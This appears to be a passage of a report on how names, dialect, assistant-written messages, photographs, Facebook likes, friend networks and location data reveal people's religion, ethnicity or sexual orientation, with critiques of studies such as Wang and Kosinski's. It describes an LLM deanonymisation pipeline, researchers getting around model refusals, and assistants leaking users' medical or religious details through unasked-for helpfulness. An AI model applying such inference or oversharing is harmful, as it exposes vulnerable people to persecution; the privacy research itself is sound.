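None of the collections in the table tests sexual orientation. A model that finds someone's city 86% of the time may not find their orientation or lack of faith equally often. People have little reason to hide their city, whereas an apostate in a country that punishes apostasy has every reason to write as a believer would. But people who trust a pseudonym may write about their loss of faith because they cannot discuss it anywhere else. Direct statements about religion or sexual orientation are rare in at least one setting. Of the 428,865 ChatGPT messages in which Zaman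 and Garimella found personal information, about 3% concerned religion and 0.11% sexual orientation.

### Names

A name is a very short text, and the only kind of text with good data on ethnicity and religion, because some official records list these alongside names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) gave LLMs names, usually with a rough location, and compared the answers with voter files, land records and the legal status of elected officials. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash, the best of six models, was wrong.

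| Task | Wrong | Wrong if guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Race of voters in Florida (4 groups) | 16% | 75% |
| Religious sect of voters in Lebanon (7 groups) | 36% | 86% |
| Caste category of landowners in Bihar, India (4 groups) | 26% | 75% |
| Caste category of village heads in Rajasthan, India (4 groups) | 43% | 75% |
| Whether Indian MPs in reserved seats belong to a Scheduled Caste or a Scheduled Tribe | 1% | 50% |

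Accuracy differs widely between groups, which the averages don't show. In Lebanon, the model correctly identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters and 86% of Shia voters, but only 12% of Roman Catholics, slightly worse than chance. People's exposure depends on whether their community has distinctive names, and families whose names are unusual for their community may be mistaken for members of another and suffer the consequences.

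Lebanon's government doesn't need a model to infer voters' sect, because voter registration already records it. The method matters more where no such record exists. Dasanaike obtained complete voter rolls for five countries from public websites and online archives. In India, the model's estimates of the Hindu and Muslim shares of the population came within half a percentage point of the census. It may still have misclassified many individuals, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. But anyone with a public list of names could use the method to make a rough register of religion.

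Inferring sensitive attributes from text predates LLMs. *It's All in the Name* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2020) trained small models to infer religion from the letter patterns in South Asian names. The models could do this for names they had never seen, and they were more accurate when also given the name of a parent or spouse.

An LLM may not be more accurate than a tool built for the task. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested ten tools, seven of them older ones, on several sets of names, including those of about 18,000 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of these voters, and refused or answered "Unknown" for the rest. It was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, while an older classifier trained on voter files was right for 90.0% of those same voters. Across the whole sample, the classifier was right 78.5%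 of the time, almost the same accuracy as Gemini 2.5 Flash had on the 91% of voters it labelled.

The cruder tools mislabelled most members of some groups. One that used only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters as White and 17% correctly. Adding data about each voter's neighbourhood raised the correct share to 63%. When the older classifier got a name wrong, the LLMs' labels were right only 11% to 21% of the time. Some names don't reveal the attribute, so a better model will not remove all of these errors.

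The main advantages of LLMs are breadth and price. They don't need labelled names from the country in question, and Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in fees to run roughly 40,000 names through each hosted model. Dasanaike also used an LLM's answers to train small models that run on a local computer at no further cost. AI companies cannot refuse requests made to these local models.

### Dialect

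Dialect can reveal where someone comes from even if they never mention a place. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes the place names it detects, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The remaining text included regional slang and local phrases. Such clues could also reveal that someone belongs to an ethnic group or religious community with its own way of speaking, although the study did not measure this.

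Dialect also misleads models. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model tended to classify fluent English without local words as American. It placed 124 people outside the four countries where they lived, including 113 in the United States or Britain. It misplaced nearly half of the Pakistani users. Brazilians were easier to recognise because they wrote in Portuguese. Language choice can be a stronger signal than dialect, and some states monitor writing in minority languages.

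### Messages that AI assistants write

Text that people did not write can now also expose them. An AI assistant that books hotels or answers invitations may use stored information about its user's religion or illness when writing to strangers.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) measured how often an AI assistant's replies let a reader infer a user's sensitive attributes. The researchers invented ten users with ordinary memories, such as hobbies and purchases, then added records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes (Judaism, Islam, six health conditions, low income and financial distress). Five assistants replied to ten routine requests about travel, meals and meetings. A second LLM read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the user. The researchers counted only cases where the assistant could fulfill the request without using the attribute, and subtracted the guesses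 that the second LLM also made when the sensitive records were absent.

When the researchers told the assistants not to overshare, the three best almost never named the attribute, but the second model could often infer it:

| Assistant | Named the attribute | Let a reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
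| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The usual cause was misplaced helpfulness. In one illustration, an assistant books a room for a user with diabetes and, without being asked, requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Letting GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer made no difference, and neither did removing the attribute's name from its memory if the surrounding details stayed.

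These rates describe a bad case, because each assistant wrote five replies and the researchers counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. Most of the attributes were medical, so the averages are weak evidence about religion. Still, a filter that searches outgoing messages for forbidden words would have missed nearly all of these leaks, and the user may not have read the message.

### From an attribute to a named person

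An inference about a pseudonymous account endangers its owner only if someone can identify them. Until recently, this took a skilled investigator hours per account, which protected most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) showed that LLMs can now do much of this work.

The researchers first took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles and gave the rest to an LLM agent that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tried the agent on redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had conducted and published. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists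 who had talked about past research, though nobody could confirm this.

For larger tests, the researchers built a four-step system. An LLM summarises what each account reveals about its owner. A search then finds the profiles with the most similar summaries, another LLM picks the best match or none, and a final step scores how likely the match is to be right. Raising the required score gives fewer but more reliable matches.

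The researchers used the system to search about 89,000 candidates for the Hacker News accounts of 987 people, starting from their LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Starting from a known person is the more worrying direction for a dissident, because the authorities may already have a name and want to know what that person says in private.

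The system did much worse when it had less information about a user. In a test that used only film discussions on Reddit, it matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A larger pool of candidates offers only a little protection. On the Hacker News task, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates reduced the share of accounts the system found at 90% precision from 68% to 55%.

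People who link their account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so these figures probably overstate how many careful users the system would find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that its matches should be just as reliable for other people. They estimate that it would find 9% of the users who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had one. That estimate goes beyond their data, because to reach 90% precision at those odds, the system could make only about one false match per million users who have no match, and they tested only 5,000 such users. A state that searched a whole population for a few hundred dissidents might therefore accuse many more innocent people than the estimate suggests.

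The researchers did not publish their code. They doubt that AI companies can block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

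## Inferring attributes from faces and other images

Pseudonymous writers can leave their faces out of their posts, but people on dating sites and social networks usually show theirs. Since 2017, researchers have debated whether a face reveals anything beyond its owner's identity.

### How a face becomes a score

A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists, which is how the network recognises people. The same numbers can be used to infer attributes. Someone collects photographs of people whose attribute they already know, then trains a simple classifier to find which numbers tend to differ between the groups.

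The best-known studies start with VGG-Face, a network trained on a million photographs of 2,622 celebrities, as Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, explains. The network's last layer decides which celebrity a face belongs to. Without that layer, it outputs 4,096 numbers per face. A standard statistical technique condenses these to 500, $x_1, \ldots, x_{500}$, and a logistic regression combines them into a score:

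$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + \cdots + w_{500} x_{500})}}$$

The score $p$ lies between 0 and 1. Fitting the classifier means choosing the constant $b$ and the weights $w_1, \ldots, w_{500}$ so that people with the attribute tend to get high scores and everyone else low ones. Researchers split the data into 20 parts, fit the weights on 19 of them, score the remaining part, and repeat until they have scored every part. If they have several photographs of one person, they average that person's scores.

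Ordinary face recognition software and a set of labelled photographs are enough to infer sensitive attributes from faces, without the expense of training a neural network.

### Wang and Kosinski's study

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University applied this method to sexual orientation. They used more than 35,000 photographs from a US dating site, all of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight. The classifier had an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Human judges scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women on the same photographs.

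In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang describe the top result as telling gay and straight men apart 91% of the time. That figure is the AUC, not the share of flagged men who would be gay.

Wang and Kosinski also built a classifier that used only the shape of the face, measured as distances between points on features such as the eyes, nose and jaw. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. With the outline of the face alone, the AUC was 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

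Wang and Kosinski linked this result to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that sexual orientation depends on exposure to certain hormones in the womb. According to the theory, the same hormones shape the face, so gay people should have faces slightly less typical of their sex. The averages of the faces that the classifier picked out as gay or straight fitted this prediction. They argued that grooming was unlikely to explain the result because people can't easily change the outline of their face.

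Kosinski and Wang wrote in their paper that the results gave "strong support" to the theory, in a passage quoted by The Conversation. They later replied that they never meant to study the origins of sexual orientation, and that the match with the theory is instead evidence that the classifier is valid. But the match is weak evidence that the classifier detects bodily traits rather than grooming, because the average faces could look much the same if gay people's grooming were on average less typical of their sex.

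### Grooming, glasses and camera angle

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, then researchers at Google, and the psychologist Alexander Todorov made this case in the essay *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They noticed that the average gay and straight faces in Wang and Kosinski's paper differed in make-up, glasses, facial hair and brightness. They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 questions about their appearance and habits, and found that gay and straight respondents differed on average in the same ways. Leuner reports that answers to just eight yes/no questions gave an AUC of 0.70 for women, almost the same as the classifier achieved with one photograph.

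This doesn't explain the classifier that used only face shape, since it had no information about make-up or glasses. For that classifier, the essay points to camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. If gay and straight people tend to hold the camera at different heights, a classifier could mistake the difference in angle for a difference in face shape. The essay includes photographs its three authors took of themselves from different angles, with and without glasses, to show how much a face can seem to change.

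The survey shows that, at least for women, presentation carries enough information to produce results like these, but not that the classifier used that information. According to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, the essay concluded that the privacy threat came less from AI than from mass surveillance.

This dispute mixes up three questions: whether such a classifier works on the photographs in the original sample, whether it works on other photographs, and whether it measures anything about the body. The answers can differ, because a classifier that only detects lighting could still work well on photographs from one dating site.

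### Two replications

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the study with 20,910 new dating-site photographs of people from many countries, most of them white or Asian. Dawei Wang (not Kosinski's co-author) also repeated it in a doctoral thesis, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), using photographs of 5,124 men and 10,340 women from one US dating site. The table shows the AUC in each study.

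| Study | Photographs per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski | 3 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Wang and Kosinski | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Leuner | 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Dawei Wang | All available | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Both replications did clearly better than chance, though their results for men were mostly worse than the original's. Leuner's results probably overstate how much a face reveals. All of the straight people's photographs came from a general dating site, while over 90% of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two sites that cater only to gay users. A classifier could therefore do well by telling the websites apart, and Leuner acknowledges that the sites may compress images differently. Leuner also doesn't mention keeping each person's photographs together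 when dividing the data for training and testing. If they were split up, the classifier may have been tested on people whose faces it had already learned. Dawei Wang's study avoided both problems.

An anonymous reanalysis, which the statistician Andrew Gelman described in the blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, has cast doubt on the original numbers. The critics shuffled Wang and Kosinski's published data five million times and applied the paper's procedure for selecting photographs each time. They always got between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, whereas the paper reported 3,947. When they refitted the classifier after one of these shuffles, every AUC was below 0.57.

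Gelman thought the dataset had probably not been put together quite as the paper stated, but he did not check the raw data or run the code. Wang and Kosinski had added noise to the published data and reordered the face measurements to protect people's anonymity. A mistake in the reordering could also have broken the link between faces and labels, which would push the AUC towards 0.5. The replications used their own photographs, so an error in the original data would not affect their results.

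### Face or presentation?

Leuner ran several tests to find out what the classifiers were using. The first used two portraits of each of the essay's three authors, with changes to glasses, camera angle, and facial hair or make-up. Each of three classifiers gave the same label to both portraits of each person. Leuner put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512. That figure assumes that the classifiers work independently and are equally likely to give either label, but they had all learned from the same photographs. VGG-Face was also built to recognise a person despite changes in appearance, so two pictures of one person should get similar scores. Six photographs are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

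Leuner also balanced the men's photographs so that half in each group showed facial hair. The AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, and balancing for glasses gave the same result, so neither feature alone explains the result for men. Leuner did not run a similar test for make-up.

Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, with coefficients of at most 0.16. But Leuner had already excluded photographs in which the head was tilted or turned far from the camera. Leuner also tested each angle separately, so a combination could still matter.

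In the most revealing test, Leuner blurred each photograph into 25 coloured squares, which removes nearly all information about the shape of the features. The AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, almost the same as the shape classifier achieved with one photograph (0.62 and 0.72). Colour and brightness alone were therefore as useful as the shape of the face, though some of this could reflect differences between the websites.

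Dawei Wang found similar signs in photographs from a single site. The classifier became less accurate as Wang covered the middle of each picture with larger rectangles, but it still beat chance when only a thin border, 3.3% of the picture, remained. Gay and straight users' photographs also differed in average brightness, about as much in the background as on the face. This suggests that an apparent difference in skin tone came from the lighting, the location or editing. The journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), adds that the average brightness of red, green and blue in each photograph was enough to beat chance.

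These findings undermine one of Kosinski and Wang's main defences. In their reply, they say that their classifier used the face and not the background, and that VGG-Face had learned to rely on features that don't change from one photograph to the next. But a network that has learned to recognise faces can still record the lighting.

The evidence for the hormonal explanation is even weaker. That explanation relied heavily on the outline of the face, which was at least as useful as any other feature in Wang and Kosinski's data. In Leuner's data, the outline was among the least useful features and the eyes were the most useful. If hormones had shaped faces in a consistent way, the same features should have stood out in both samples. Some bodily difference may still exist, but none of these studies isolates one.

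### Would it work on other photographs?

Kosinski and Wang say that their classifier was about as accurate on a separate set of Facebook profile pictures. This is the best evidence that it works beyond dating sites. But people also choose their Facebook pictures, and may present themselves there much as they do on dating sites. A passport photograph or a frame from a street camera would contain far less information about how people choose to present themselves, and none of the studies described here tested either kind of image.

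The replications don't fill this gap, because Leuner and Dawei Wang each fitted a new classifier to their own photographs. They showed that the method works again, but not that a classifier trained on photographs from one country or website works on photographs from another. Its accuracy would probably fall, since different features mattered in different samples. A police force that wanted to use the method would therefore need labelled photographs of people like those it was targeting, which is one reason leaked dating profiles are so dangerous.

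The classifiers also leave some people out. Wang and Kosinski studied only white people and excluded bisexual people, and Leuner excluded anyone interested in more than one gender. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, criticised the original study for treating everyone as either gay or straight. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue more generally that such research strips a social phenomenon of its context. They suggest at least adding a third category for cases where the classifier is unsure. The people in these samples had also stated their orientation on a public dating profile, whereas those in most danger often hide theirs and may dress and pose to conceal it.

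It matters little to the person at risk whether the signal comes from facial structure or from grooming. Kosinski and Wang point out that people make many grooming choices unconsciously, and that removing the signs might mean changing how they live. Dawei Wang argues that presentation is even harder to protect than the face, because someone can cover their face but doesn't know which other details to hide. The distinction matters more for how much people trust the result, because police who believe that a machine has measured something innate may be less willing to accept that it made a mistake.

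### Should the study have been published?

Kosinski and Wang say they found their results disturbing and published them as a warning. In their view, companies and governments already knew that face recognition software could expose such traits, but the people at risk did not. They used widely available tools and say their work gave no advantage to anyone wanting to invade people's privacy. As a precedent, they cite Kosinski's 2013 paper on inferring personal traits from Facebook "likes", which they credit with prompting Facebook to stop showing likes publicly by default.

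Todorov called using AI to read people's character from their faces "morally abhorrent". His objection holds even if the technology doesn't work, because talking about it might encourage repressive governments to try. Leuner adds that people in the targeted groups may live in fear merely because they believe a government can do this.

GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, urged the media to debunk the study, and its chief digital officer said that technology "cannot identify someone's sexual orientation". This is true in the sense that no classifier can be certain about anyone, but it could falsely reassure people. Mattson, one of Gelman's co-authors, commented on Gelman's post that queer artists and organisations had already been studying these risks, and found it patronising for outsiders to present themselves as sounding the alarm.

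The warning was partly justified, because the study drew attention to a method that others could repeat with ordinary software. But the finding that photographs can expose people was enough for a warning, and adding a theory about hormones made the tool look more scientific than it was. The policy change that Kosinski and Wang cite followed a different paper, and they name no protection that resulted from this one.

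They concede that privacy laws cannot stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, and conclude that gay people's safety ultimately depends on tolerance and human rights. That may be true in the long run, but it does little to help someone whose government is already looking for them.

### Ethnicity

Ethnicity labels are harder to define than labels for sexual orientation, although many people believe they can see ethnicity. Dating-site users state which gender they are interested in, so researchers can compare a classifier's output with what people say about themselves. Ethnicity labels often come from someone else looking at the same photograph, so a high score may show only that the output matches the observer's judgment.

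To limit a study's sample to white people, Dawei Wang used software that estimates ethnicity from a photograph and kept only those whom it most often labelled white. Wang then looked at photographs of 400 of them and judged that at most two were mislabelled, an accuracy of 99.5%. But this check relied on Wang's own judgment, and it covered only people the software had accepted, so it could not show how many white people the software had wrongly rejected. Wang also left out Latinos "to avoid ambiguity", while noting that some might consider themselves white. These choices are reasonable for a study of something else, but the 99.5% does not measure how well software can infer the ethnicity of people in an ordinary crowd.

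People disagree about ethnicity in photographs as well. In a small check for *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people which of 22 kinds of private information they could infer from 65 images. Participants agreed more than 90% of the time about objective matters, such as whether an image contained medical information, but 55% to 68% of the time about subjective attributes, such as race or ethnicity and emotional state.

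Authorities can also create the categories they claim to measure. In 1937, researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa measured the bodies of 133 "coloured" men. A historical study that Leuner quotes argues that such work eventually helped the state recognise "coloured" people as a separate racial group, to which it could apply apartheid laws.

A classifier trained on an authority's labels learns that authority's idea of what a group looks like. Chinese companies have sold cameras marketed as able to detect Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Such a camera endangers anyone it classifies as Uyghur, including people who are not. Rwandan killers similarly misidentified people by their appearance when they murdered Hutu who looked Tutsi.

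### Photographs without people

A photograph can still reveal a lot about people after their faces are covered or cropped out. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text or images, can read signs, recognise products and draw on general knowledge about where people use those products.

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI models could infer personal attributes from photographs on Reddit, most of which did not show the person who posted them. One showed a student's room with the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on the wall. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, inferred that the student probably lived in Wisconsin.

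The researchers labelled the photographs by hand, with the help of online searches, and dropped any labels that the users' comments contradicted. This left 554 labels covering eight attributes, including sex, age, income, education and location. They tested seven models, which inferred up to 77.6% of the attributes correctly. Some models initially refused many of the requests, but the researchers easily got around the refusals.

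Small details often mattered. When the researchers let the models choose parts of a photograph to enlarge, such as a document on a kitchen wall that was too small to read, accuracy for precise location rose from 59.2% to 65.8%. The models also worked 480 times as fast as the human labellers, at less than a hundredth of the cost. More capable models were more accurate, and today's models are much more capable than those of 2024.

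The 77.6% figure covers only attributes that a human had been able to work out, a weakness it shares with the Reddit study of text by Staab and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study. The eight attributes did not include religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A photograph of a home can contain signs of someone's religion, but the study did not measure how often models detect them or wrongly infer religion from a decoration or souvenir.

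### How visual details add up

Many tools for protecting privacy in photographs look for one sensitive item at a time, such as a face or a passport. But details that are harmless on their own can identify someone in combination. Tsaprazlis and colleagues give the example of a photograph that shows a patient's wristband, a room number and an unusual medical device. Together, these may leave only a few possible people, and a hospital's appointment records could narrow them down to one.

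The researchers sorted private information into four levels:

1. Details that identify someone on their own, such as a recognisable face or a passport number.
2. Details that reveal something sensitive or need only a little more information to identify someone, such as a full name or an illness. Religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation also belong here.
3. Details that become risky in combination, such as age, occupation or clues about location.
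4. Details that are usually harmless, such as belongings or the inside of a home.

They then gave each photograph a score. If $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the numbers of details at each level, the score starts from a weighted sum:

$$S = 330c_1 + 30c_2 + 5c_3 + c_4$$

The researchers chose the weights so that one detail at a given level outweighs any combination of details at lower levels. They then rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

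This rule doesn't fit well with the idea that combining details increases risk. The paper cites a finding that a postcode, date of birth and gender are together enough to identify 87% of Americans. Those three details belong to level 3 and add up to 15 points, while a full name alone gets 30, even if thousands of people share it. The sum also ignores how details interact, so two clues that point to the same city count as much as two that together single out one person. The score is therefore better at ranking how sensitive a photograph's contents are than at estimating how easily someone could identify its owner.

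The researchers tested eight models on 6,736 images. The leading models could distinguish broad levels of severity, especially with the four-level scheme as a guide, but tended to underestimate risks from combinations. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had supplied the labels, so the test partly measured whether models' answers matched those of other models. In the human check, GPT-5.1 matched people's answers 81.5% of the time and Gemini 74.6%, while people agreed with one another 87.4%.

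The models reported more privacy risks than people did in most categories, but they missed race or ethnicity about a quarter of the time. A privacy filter built on such a model could therefore overlook one of the attributes people are most often persecuted for. The researchers also trained a much smaller model that nearly matched the leading ones at this task. It could run on a person's own device and warn them about a photo before they post it, without sending the photo to a company.

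## Inferring attributes from online behaviour, contacts and location

People choose what to write and which photographs to post, but they have much less say over the records that apps and platforms keep of what they click on, whom they know and where they go. Zaman and Garimella point out that advertisers have used such records to infer people's age, gender and income for more than two decades. The same records can reveal sensitive attributes.

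### Facebook likes

Four years before the Stanford study of faces, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how much people reveal by clicking "like" on Facebook. Their paper, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers they had recruited through a Facebook app.

They began with a matrix, $A$, with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked, such as bands, films and brands. A cell contained 1 if the user had liked the thing and 0 if not. The average user had liked 170 things, so about 0.3% of the cells contained a 1.

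A model fitted directly to so many columns would pick up a lot of coincidences. The researchers therefore compressed the matrix with a standard technique called singular value decomposition, which approximates it as the product of three much smaller matrices:

$$A \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

Each row of $U_k$ describes one user with $k$ numbers, each row of $V_k$ describes one thing people liked in the same way, and $\Sigma_k$ gives the weight of each of the $k$ dimensions. People with similar tastes get similar numbers, even if they have few likes in common. The researchers set $k$ to 100 for most attributes and to 30 for sexual orientation, because fewer users had stated theirs. As in the studies of faces, they then used logistic regression to turn each user's numbers into a probability, and tested the model on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

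Only the regression requires data on people whose attribute is already known. Some platforms already compress their users' behaviour in a similar way to recommend films or friends, so they need only some labelled users to infer a new attribute.

| Attribute | AUC | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity (African American or white) | 0.95 | The researchers' judgment of profile pictures |
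| Sexual orientation, men | 0.88 | The gender users said they were interested in |
| Sexual orientation, women | 0.75 | The gender users said they were interested in |
| Politics (Democrat or Republican) | 0.85 | Users' profiles |
| Religion (Christian or Muslim) | 0.82 | Users' profiles |

The paper's 88% figure for telling gay and straight men apart is again an AUC, not a precision. Only 4.3% of the men counted as gay, so most of the men the model flagged could still be straight.

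Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked anything explicitly gay. The model relied mainly on likes of popular pages, including ones about pop music and television, each of which was only slightly informative. Even one random like carried some information about a person, though each further like added less. Kosinski and colleagues conclude that avoiding explicitly gay content may not be enough to hide one's orientation.

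As with the dating-site photographs, the labels for orientation and religion came from people who had stated theirs, so the study is weaker evidence about people who hide them. A model that separates American Muslims from American Christians may be relying on differences in upbringing and culture, so it might still classify someone who has lost their Muslim faith as Muslim.

*Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) found that people's activity in non-political Reddit forums was also enough to predict their political ideology very accurately.

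### Friends who disclose

Some inferences don't require the person to have done anything revealing. In 2007, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began a class project on whether a man's Facebook friends revealed his sexual orientation. They started with 1,544 straight, 21 bisexual and 33 gay men in the MIT network who had stated their orientation, according to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009).

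The students calculated the percentage of each man's friends who identified as gay men. This percentage was between 3 and 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men (Marcus, *'Too much information'*, 2009). They fitted a logistic regression to these percentages and applied it to 947 men who had not stated their orientation. The students knew offline that ten of these men were gay, and the model classified all ten as gay. It was less accurate for women and bisexual people.

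Ten people are too few to measure the program's accuracy. All ten were gay, so the check could not measure how many straight men the program had wrongly flagged. And if two fellow students knew these men were gay, the men were probably not the most secretive in the network. Judith Donath, who ran a research group on social media at MIT, told ABC News that such a program might not find people who choose to be most discreet.

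Still, the study shows why keeping quiet about one's orientation offers limited protection. As Hal Abelson, the computer scientist who taught the class, said, "Information about me isn't just about me." Suppose a man never mentions his orientation, but 12 of his 200 friends say on their profiles that they are gay, while a typical straight man at his university has one or two such friends. Those 12 friends are evidence that he may be gay. He cannot remove this evidence by deleting his own posts, because it comes from other people's profiles, and hiding his list of friends may not help if he still appears on theirs.

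The method counts disclosures, so it doesn't work where every gay person or apostate stays silent. But someone who emigrates and comes out in a safer country could unknowingly expose friends still at home.

A social network can hold information about people who never joined it, because members often upload their address books. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) inferred a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members from members' contacts with each other and their email contacts outside the network. A platform could therefore learn who belongs to a religious minority's social circle, even if some of those people have never had an account.

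People can hide some of their relationships. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* found that dropping a few carefully chosen contacts works better than adding new ones. But this is a lot to ask of someone who may depend on those contacts for support.

### Visits to mosques, churches and bars

Many phone apps send the device's location to data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal data. A single visit to a mosque is weak evidence of the owner's religion, since the phone could belong to a tourist, an electrician or someone waiting for a bus outside. If the phone is there for Friday prayers most weeks of the year, its owner is probably a worshipper, because each further visit makes a coincidence less likely. Regular visits to a church or a gay bar allow similar inferences about religion or sexuality, although people who work there will have location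 records much like those of people who go by choice.

The same data can identify the person, because most phones are at their owner's home overnight. The app itself can also be a proxy, since a record from a prayer app suggests that the user is Muslim wherever the phone is.

In November 2020, Vice reported that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with over 98 million downloads, was sending precise location data to X-Mode, an American data broker whose customers included defence contractors. Muslim Pro ended the arrangement, which it said had begun four weeks earlier. The dating app Muslim Mingle had also supplied data to X-Mode, according to Religion News Service's *Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app, stops providing user data*. Separately, US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a location product from Babel Street, to support operations overseas, according to the Business & Human Rights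 Resource Centre.

The Markup (2022) later obtained a list of apps that had sold data to X-Mode. It included four more Muslim prayer apps and a dating app for gay and bisexual people. The Markup could not establish which apps' data had reached military contractors. Buying such data doesn't mean using it to sort people by religion, but a buyer could have used it that way. In the Burrill case, a small news site did something similar with data from another vendor.

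American rules on data brokers have since become stricter. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, announced an order that bars X-Mode's successor, Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. Outlogic must also take steps to stop its customers from linking the data to bars and other places that serve LGBTQ people. The commission has reached similar settlements with several other brokers. In April 2024, Congress also passed a law that forbids brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

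These changes do little for the people in most danger. The orders bind only the companies they name, and the 2024 law protects Americans but does not protect Iranian or Chinese citizens from their own governments. Those governments may not need a broker, since mobile operators know roughly where every phone on their network is.

### Facebook's advertising interests

Platforms also infer sensitive attributes for their own purposes. Facebook assigns each user a list of "interests" based on their activity, and advertisers choose which interests to target. A Spanish researcher received an ad aimed at gay men and discovered that Facebook had listed "Homosexuality" among his interests, although he had never stated his orientation on Facebook.

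Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues (2019), in *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?*, measured how common such labels were. They collected more than 126,000 interests that Facebook had assigned to about 4,500 volunteers. Software narrowed these down to 4,452, and a panel of 12 people judged 2,092 of them to be sensitive under EU data protection law. The researchers then used Facebook's advertising tool to find what share of users in 197 countries had at least one of the 1,000 most common sensitive interests. In February 2019, it was 67% of users, or about 22% of the countries' total population.

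These figures overstate the number of people whose labels could lead to persecution. Even a stricter list of 15 interests, checked by an expert from Spain's data protection authority, includes pregnancy and veganism alongside Judaism and homosexuality. A third of users had at least one interest from that list.

Cuevas and colleagues looked at Facebook's use of the label "Homosexuality" in 11 countries where, by their account, gay people could face the death penalty. Facebook had given the label to 540,000 people in Saudi Arabia (2.1% of its users there) and 620,000 in Nigeria (2.4%). Across the 11 countries, the share ranged from 1% in Mauritania to 12.3% in Afghanistan.

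The label does not mean that someone is gay, because Facebook could assign an interest after a person clicked on a single ad or liked a single page. The Afghan share was nearly three times the worldwide one, and many of the Afghans counted had probably just read about the subject, perhaps disapprovingly. But police or vigilantes who obtained the labels might still treat everyone who had one as gay.

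Facebook showed advertisers only the size of each group, not its members' names, but an advertiser can still show an ad only to people with a particular label and then try to trick them into revealing who they are. Cuevas and colleagues estimate that this would cost between €0.015 and €1.50 per person.

*Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) had already used test campaigns to show that Facebook earned money from sensitive interests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, changed little at first. Nine months later, the share of EU users with a sensitive interest had fallen by about one percentage point. Facebook had removed 25 of the 2,092 sensitive interests. The 25 included Islam, Christianity and communism, but not homosexuality.

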